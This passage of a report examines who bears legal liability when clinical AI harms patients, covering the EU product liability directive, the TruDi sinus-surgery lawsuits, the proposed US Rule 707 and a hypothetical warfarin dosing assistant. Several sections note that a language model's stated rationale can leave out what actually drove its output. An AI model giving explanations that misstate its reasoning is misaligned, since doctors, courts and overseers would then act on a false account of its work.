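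Contracts mostly determine who pays after a patient wins a claim. A developer's contract with a hospital may cap what the developer owes the hospital. It may also contain an indemnity clause, in which the hospital promises to reimburse the developer for any damages. Under English law, a business can't exclude its liability for injuries caused by its negligence, but two businesses can still agree which of them will bear the cost. A hospital that had paid the warfarin patient could ask a court to make the developer contribute, unless the hospital had given up that right by contract.

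| | US | England | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against the clinician | Negligence under state law | Negligence; the NHS pays for its hospital staff | National law, usually based on fault |
| Claim against the developer | Strict liability, but courts disagree about software | Strict liability for goods; perhaps only negligence for software | Strict liability that expressly includes software, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
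| Access to the developer's documents | Broad once a lawsuit begins, limited before | During a lawsuit, and sometimes before it | New duty to disclose once a claim is plausible |
| Who decides | Often a jury | A judge | A judge |

### The new EU rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules. It defines software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules. But if a developer substantially modifies an AI system through an update, the date of the update determines which rules apply. A patient will therefore need to know which version her doctor used and when it was released.

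The patient still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive helps her do this through presumptions and access to evidence.

If the claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so the developer could not simply hand over millions of lines of raw logs.

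The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The patient shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. For example, a bleed is typically consistent with a defect that makes a system recommend too much warfarin.

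A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If a patient still faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its effect after the developer has disclosed its evidence, but can show that the defect or the causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The directive's introductory text mentions machine learning, and one of its examples is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. A patient may therefore win without any faithful explanation of the output. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions.

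The rules leave at least two gaps for clinical AI. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the developer's disposal, so a developer that deleted its logs on schedule, before anyone complained, could argue that it had nothing to disclose and didn't breach the duty. The duty may also not extend to replays. Under the directive, defendants are expected to compile and classify evidence they already have, but a replay runs the model again and creates new evidence. Courts will have to decide whether they can order one.

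An older ruling may help patients when many copies of the software share a fault. In a 2015 case about Boston Scientific pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU Court of Justice held that if a group of devices has a potential defect, a court can treat every device in the group as defective, without proof that a particular one had failed. Every hospital using the same version of a dosing assistant has the same software, so a patient could cite this ruling together with a lookback audit. The developer would reply that a copied plan misleads the assistant only at hospitals whose staff copy old plans.

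Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. A patient generally can't rely on an EU directive against a private company until her country has written it into law. If her country is late, the old law would still apply, though judges would have to interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible. Countries may differ on whether a developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the product.

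The directive covers only manufacturers and others in the supply chain. In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against organisations that use AI. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A patient suing a hospital for careless use of AI therefore depends on national law and may find it easier to get evidence from the developer than from the hospital.

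### The TruDi lawsuits

The lawsuits over TruDi, the sinus-surgery navigation system, show how long it can take to get access to evidence. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi's software. Reuters found that unconfirmed reports to the FDA about the device rose from eight before the change to at least 100 afterwards.

In June 2022, at a hospital in Fort Worth, Texas, the surgeon Marc Dean used TruDi while inflating a small balloon in Erin Ralph's sinus. Ralph alleges in her lawsuit that the system misled him about the position of his instruments, that a carotid artery was injured and that the resulting clot gave her a stroke. Doctors later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. In May 2023, Dean used TruDi to operate on Donna Fernihough. Fernihough alleges in her lawsuit that a carotid artery "blew" and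 that she had a stroke the same day.

Fernihough's lawsuit also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool" and that Dean had warned him about the plan. Dean, the main witness to what TruDi displayed in both operations, had been a consultant for Acclarent since 2014. According to a federal database, the company paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, including at least $135,000 for work related to TruDi.

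Acclarent denies the allegations and says in court filings that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Integra said there was no credible evidence linking the device or its AI to any injury. Reuters couldn't verify the lawsuits' allegations.

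Acclarent's description of its AI makes causation harder to prove. According to a company post on LinkedIn, the machine-learning software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses, but the lawsuits mainly complain about the displayed position of the instruments. Asharq Al-Awsat lists the AI functions, the instrument tracking, and the way staff set up and used the system as possible causes of a wrong position. If the tracking was at fault, Acclarent might still be liable for a defective product, but the claim that AI made it less safe would fail. Nobody can determine the cause without the device's records and the company's test results.

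Ralph tried to get some of this evidence before suing. Texas courts can order testimony before a lawsuit if the likely benefit outweighs the burden, and a trial judge ordered Acclarent to answer questions and produce documents. An appeals court overturned that order on 7 June 2024. The court said Ralph had given reasons to suspect the product but hadn't explained why she needed the evidence before suing (Walker, 2024, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*). She already had a sworn statement from Dean and testimony from the company that had monitored her nerves during the operation. Acclarent had also offered to identify the supplier of the AI and to state whether the FDA had approved its inclusion.

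Ralph's evidence did not yet explain the injury. According to her lawyer, Dean's records showed that he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", and the monitoring company had testified that its equipment seemed to be working properly. The lawyer wanted to know who had checked that the software wasn't making "predictive guesses" about sinus anatomy. The lawyer said the deadline for suing Acclarent was 21 June, two weeks after the ruling.

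The court's concern was reasonable, because companies would face a great many requests if anyone with a suspicion could inspect their files. But under this rule, an injured patient may have to start an expensive lawsuit to find out whether she has a good claim. Ralph's lawyer told the court that she wanted to avoid that.

Ralph later sued. On 21 September 2026, the Fifth Court of Appeals in Texas rejected a petition from Acclarent about blacked-out passages in lawsuit documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The lawsuit was presumably Ralph's, since Fernihough sued in federal court. The ruling, which came more than four years after Ralph's operation, favoured access to the documents but did not decide whether TruDi had injured anyone. In a similar dispute, on 9 March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota partly granted a request for UnitedHealth's documents on nH Predict, an algorithm that the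 insurer allegedly used to cut off payment for care.

AI logs could no longer exist by the time a dispute like Ralph's reaches this stage, so the patient's lawyer needs to ask at the start for them to be preserved. English courts can order disclosure before a claim starts if the other side is likely to be a party to it, so a patient like Ralph might have done better in England.

### A model's rationale as evidence

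A lawyer could offer the warfarin assistant's explanation to prove what the doctor read, and the hospital would only have to confirm that it was on the screen. But if the lawyer offers it to prove that the low INR was the reason for the 5 mg dose, the court needs evidence that the explanation reflects how the assistant actually arrived at that dose.

The developer would have a reason to use it that way, because the developer could then blame the hospital for the broken interface that caused the stale INR. But the replays suggest that the cause was the copied plan, which the developer's software treated as current.

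US courts have rules about out-of-court statements and about experts, but neither fits a model's output well. The hearsay rule keeps out many statements by people whom the other side can't question in court. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, considers it unlikely to apply to AI, because cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine a machine. Furman instead compares unreliable AI output to unreliable expert opinion. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's opinion must be based on sufficient facts and reliable methods. This rule clearly applies to an expert who uses AI to reach an opinion, but it is less clear what happens when a party offers the output without an expert, perhaps through an employee who only "pressed the button".

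According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party offering AI output as evidence today usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic. A proposed Rule 707 would also apply the reliability test for experts to that output. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes the committee's example, a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

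The revised draft of May 2026 requires that the evidence help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The party offering it would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and would have to give the other side notice. A rationale would probably fail this test as an account of how the model worked, because the studies of medical explanations found that these often leave out what influenced the model. A replay would have a better chance, because an expert can describe the method, give the margin of error and let the other side repeat it.

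Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee published a draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. In June 2026, the committee above it sent the rule back for revision and further study. At an expert panel on 15 October, speakers struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

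The rule could help the warfarin patient by stopping the developer from presenting the rationale as proof, but it could also force her to pay for an expert before she could use the assistant's output herself. Critics warned in the public comments that the expense of technical experts would favour the party with more money. Others expect lawyers to use reliability hearings mainly to cause delay.

Different witnesses could testify to different parts of the evidence. The doctor can describe what was on the screen. The developer's engineer can confirm that the logs are genuine and explain how the software assembled the input, but has no personal knowledge of why the model output 5 mg. An independent expert who ran the replays would be the best witness on that point.

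A lawyer opposing the rationale would probably ask:

- Did the model write the rationale before or after it chose the dose?
- How often does this model give reasons that didn't drive its answer, and who measured it?
- Did anyone change the INR and run the case again?
- Did the expert test the version that the doctor used?
- Will the developer disclose its error rates, training data and validation studies?

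Developers may object to answering the last of these questions. *Ai Forensic Tools* notes that companies that spent years on a product are reluctant to reveal how it works, but that a reliability hearing would probably require them to. If a developer refused, the rationale would be easier to attack, but the patient would also find it harder to prove a defect.

England has nothing like Rule 707. Judges there hear almost all civil injury claims without a jury and decide how much weight to give a document. They presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. This presumption has had a poor reputation since the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters on evidence from faulty accounting software. Even where the presumption is sound, it does little to show that a model's rationale is accurate, because a language model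 can run exactly as designed and still give a reason that didn't affect its answer.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

In the US, the result of a claim may depend on how jurors see a doctor who used AI. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (NEJM AI, 2025). Participants read about a radiologist who was sued after missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or lung cancer (682 participants). The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the approximate share of participants who thought the radiologist had not met it.

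| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged it more harshly when the AI had found the abnormality. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, participants judged the radiologist no more leniently than one who worked without AI, since the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In the brain-bleed case, telling participants how often the AI's positive findings were false reduced the share who blamed the radiologist for overriding it from about 73% to 49%. The effect was weaker for lung cancer.

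The participants read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and discuss the case, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. But they suggest that a doctor who overrides an AI finding needs evidence of the tool's false alarms, which perhaps only the hospital or the developer has.

The warfarin doctor made the opposite mistake and followed bad advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment closer to that situation, in which 2,000 US adults judged doctors who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice didn't give doctors similar protection. These findings might encourage some doctors to follow AI for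 their own legal safety, but they don't mean that accepting a dose is a defence, and raising a warfarin dose by two thirds is far from standard care.

### Who should bear the cost

The Medical Protection Society (MPS), which defends doctors against claims, warned in June 2026 that doctors could become a "liability sink", meaning they would bear the legal blame for faults in a system they couldn't control. In one of its examples, an AI wrongly recommends a higher warfarin dose, and the patient then needs surgery and intensive care for severe bleeding (The Guardian, 2026). The MPS argues that the doctor in this example could be held wholly liable under current UK product liability law.

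The warning applies most to doctors in private practice, because the NHS pays the compensation when one of its hospital doctors makes a mistake at work. The NHS doctor may still face a disciplinary inquiry, and the NHS may pay for a fault the developer could have prevented. The MPS has an obvious interest in moving liability away from its members, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. As long as it is unclear whether English law treats software as a product, a patient's lawyer has good reason to choose the simpler claim against the person who signed the prescription.

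NHS Resolution published guidance on indemnity and liability for AI in September 2026, on the same day as the National Commission's report. It is meant to help NHS organisations understand how the existing compensation schemes apply to their use of AI. Such guidance can reassure staff about who will pay, but it can't make a developer liable.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the US, has a similar position to the MPS. Its October 2026 framework divides responsibility among doctors, developers and healthcare organisations. The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to be responsible for preventing AI from harming patients when they don't control much of the system's development and deployment, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms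 patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also opposes clauses that shift a developer's costs to its customers.

*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) describes the AMA's underlying principle as holding accountable whoever is best placed to understand and reduce a tool's risks. This is a sensible rule for writing contracts, since it gives each party a reason to fix what it controls. It works less well if an injured patient has to apply it. In the warfarin case, the hospital controlled the notes, the developer controlled how the assistant used them, and it took replays to find out that this mattered. It would be fairer to let the patient recover the full amount from any liable party and leave those parties to divide the cost.

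Developers have reasonable objections to taking on more liability. Hospitals choose their own settings, supply the data and decide how much time doctors have to check the output, so a developer could have to pay for failures it can't see. During the negotiations over the new EU directive, industry groups also objected that disclosure duties and presumptions would encourage weak claims and endanger trade secrets. The first objection is a reason to divide liability according to how much each party controls. The second is harder to accept where the developer holds the only evidence, especially since courts can restrict who sees confidential material.

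Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" at a Newsweek conference between US hospitals and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them. Anderson said that in most states the healthcare provider is liable when a tool harms a patient. Hospitals are particularly worried about agents in high-risk uses, where staff may not know why a system acted as it did.

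Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has taken out malpractice insurance, and Anderson said that Utah was considering shared liability. He sees the policy as a possible sign that more technology companies will accept shared liability, particularly for partly autonomous systems, but one policy is weak evidence of a trend. Insurance could still help patients, because a small company may otherwise be unable to pay a large claim, and because insurers have their own reasons to demand logs and testing.

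No-fault schemes would avoid much of the argument over liability. New Zealand's public accident insurer compensates people for treatment injuries without proof of negligence, and in exchange they generally can't sue for compensation. The law's definition of treatment includes failures of equipment and support systems, so it could probably cover many AI errors. Sweden's patient insurance pays for injuries that an experienced specialist could have avoided. The US runs a narrower programme for vaccine injuries.

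These schemes still require proof that treatment caused the injury. The warfarin patient would have to show that the higher dose probably made her bleed, but not that the assistant had changed her doctor's mind or that its design was defective. This would greatly help patients who can't pay for replays. But payments are often lower than court awards, and developers have less to fear. A no-fault scheme might also never uncover the documents that Ralph has spent years seeking. A country that created one for clinical AI should require developers to help fund it according to the harm their products cause, and to cooperate with safety investigations. Otherwise the scheme could pay for the same fault repeatedly without anyone correcting it.

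### The routes in the warfarin case

The patient would have to prove something different on each route.

| Route | What she must prove | Most useful evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the doctor, paid for by the hospital | A competent doctor would not have raised the dose, and the higher dose caused the bleed | The INR of 2.7, the prescription for clarithromycin and the audit log | The assistant's advice looked reasonable |
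| The hospital's own negligence | The hospital managed the interface, notes or assistant carelessly, and this caused the bleed | Test records, error reports and staff interviews | The replays suggest that repairing the interface alone would rarely have changed the advice |
| Product liability of the developer | The assistant was defective, its advice changed the dose, and the dose caused the bleed | Replays, the original input and similar cases from the audit | She needs the developer's evidence and has more steps to prove |
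| A no-fault scheme | Treatment caused the bleed | Medical records | The infection and the antibiotic might have caused it anyway |

In England, her best claim is probably over the doctor's decision. On the invented figures, there was a 75% chance that the higher dose caused the bleed, which is enough to prove causation. She would still have to prove that raising the dose was negligent. An expert could reasonably say that a competent doctor would have checked for a recent INR before increasing the dose by two thirds, especially in a patient taking clarithromycin, whatever the assistant recommended. The claim would be strong if the current result was easy to find. If no screen showed it, the hospital's own failings would matter more.

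The claim against the developer is more difficult in England because the patient has to prove the whole chain, and the probability of that chain could be above or below 50%. The new EU rules could change the result if she lived in an EU country and the developer had released the assistant after 9 December 2026. The replays would make her claim plausible and should be enough for a disclosure order. If the court found the assistant defective because it treated an old plan as a current instruction, it could presume that the defect had caused the bleed, and the developer would then have to prove otherwise. If the evidence were too uncertain for either side to prove its case, the developer would lose because it would bear the burden of proof.

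The developer would argue that the hospital's staff had copied the old plan and that the doctor should have caught the error. Under the directive, neither point would reduce what the developer owes the patient if its product was defective and contributed to the injury. In deciding whether the product was defective, the court would also consider how people could be expected to use it, and hospital records contain many old plans. The developer could still seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

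The reason for the assistant's advice would matter most in the second dispute, between the hospital and the developer. The patient can win against the hospital without knowing why the assistant chose 5 mg, because it is enough to show that a competent doctor would have refused the dose. But the hospital and the developer need to know whether the stale result or the copied line led to the advice before they can divide the cost. If they relied on the rationale to settle, the hospital would pay for a broken interface, and the developer would have little reason to change how its software handles old notes.
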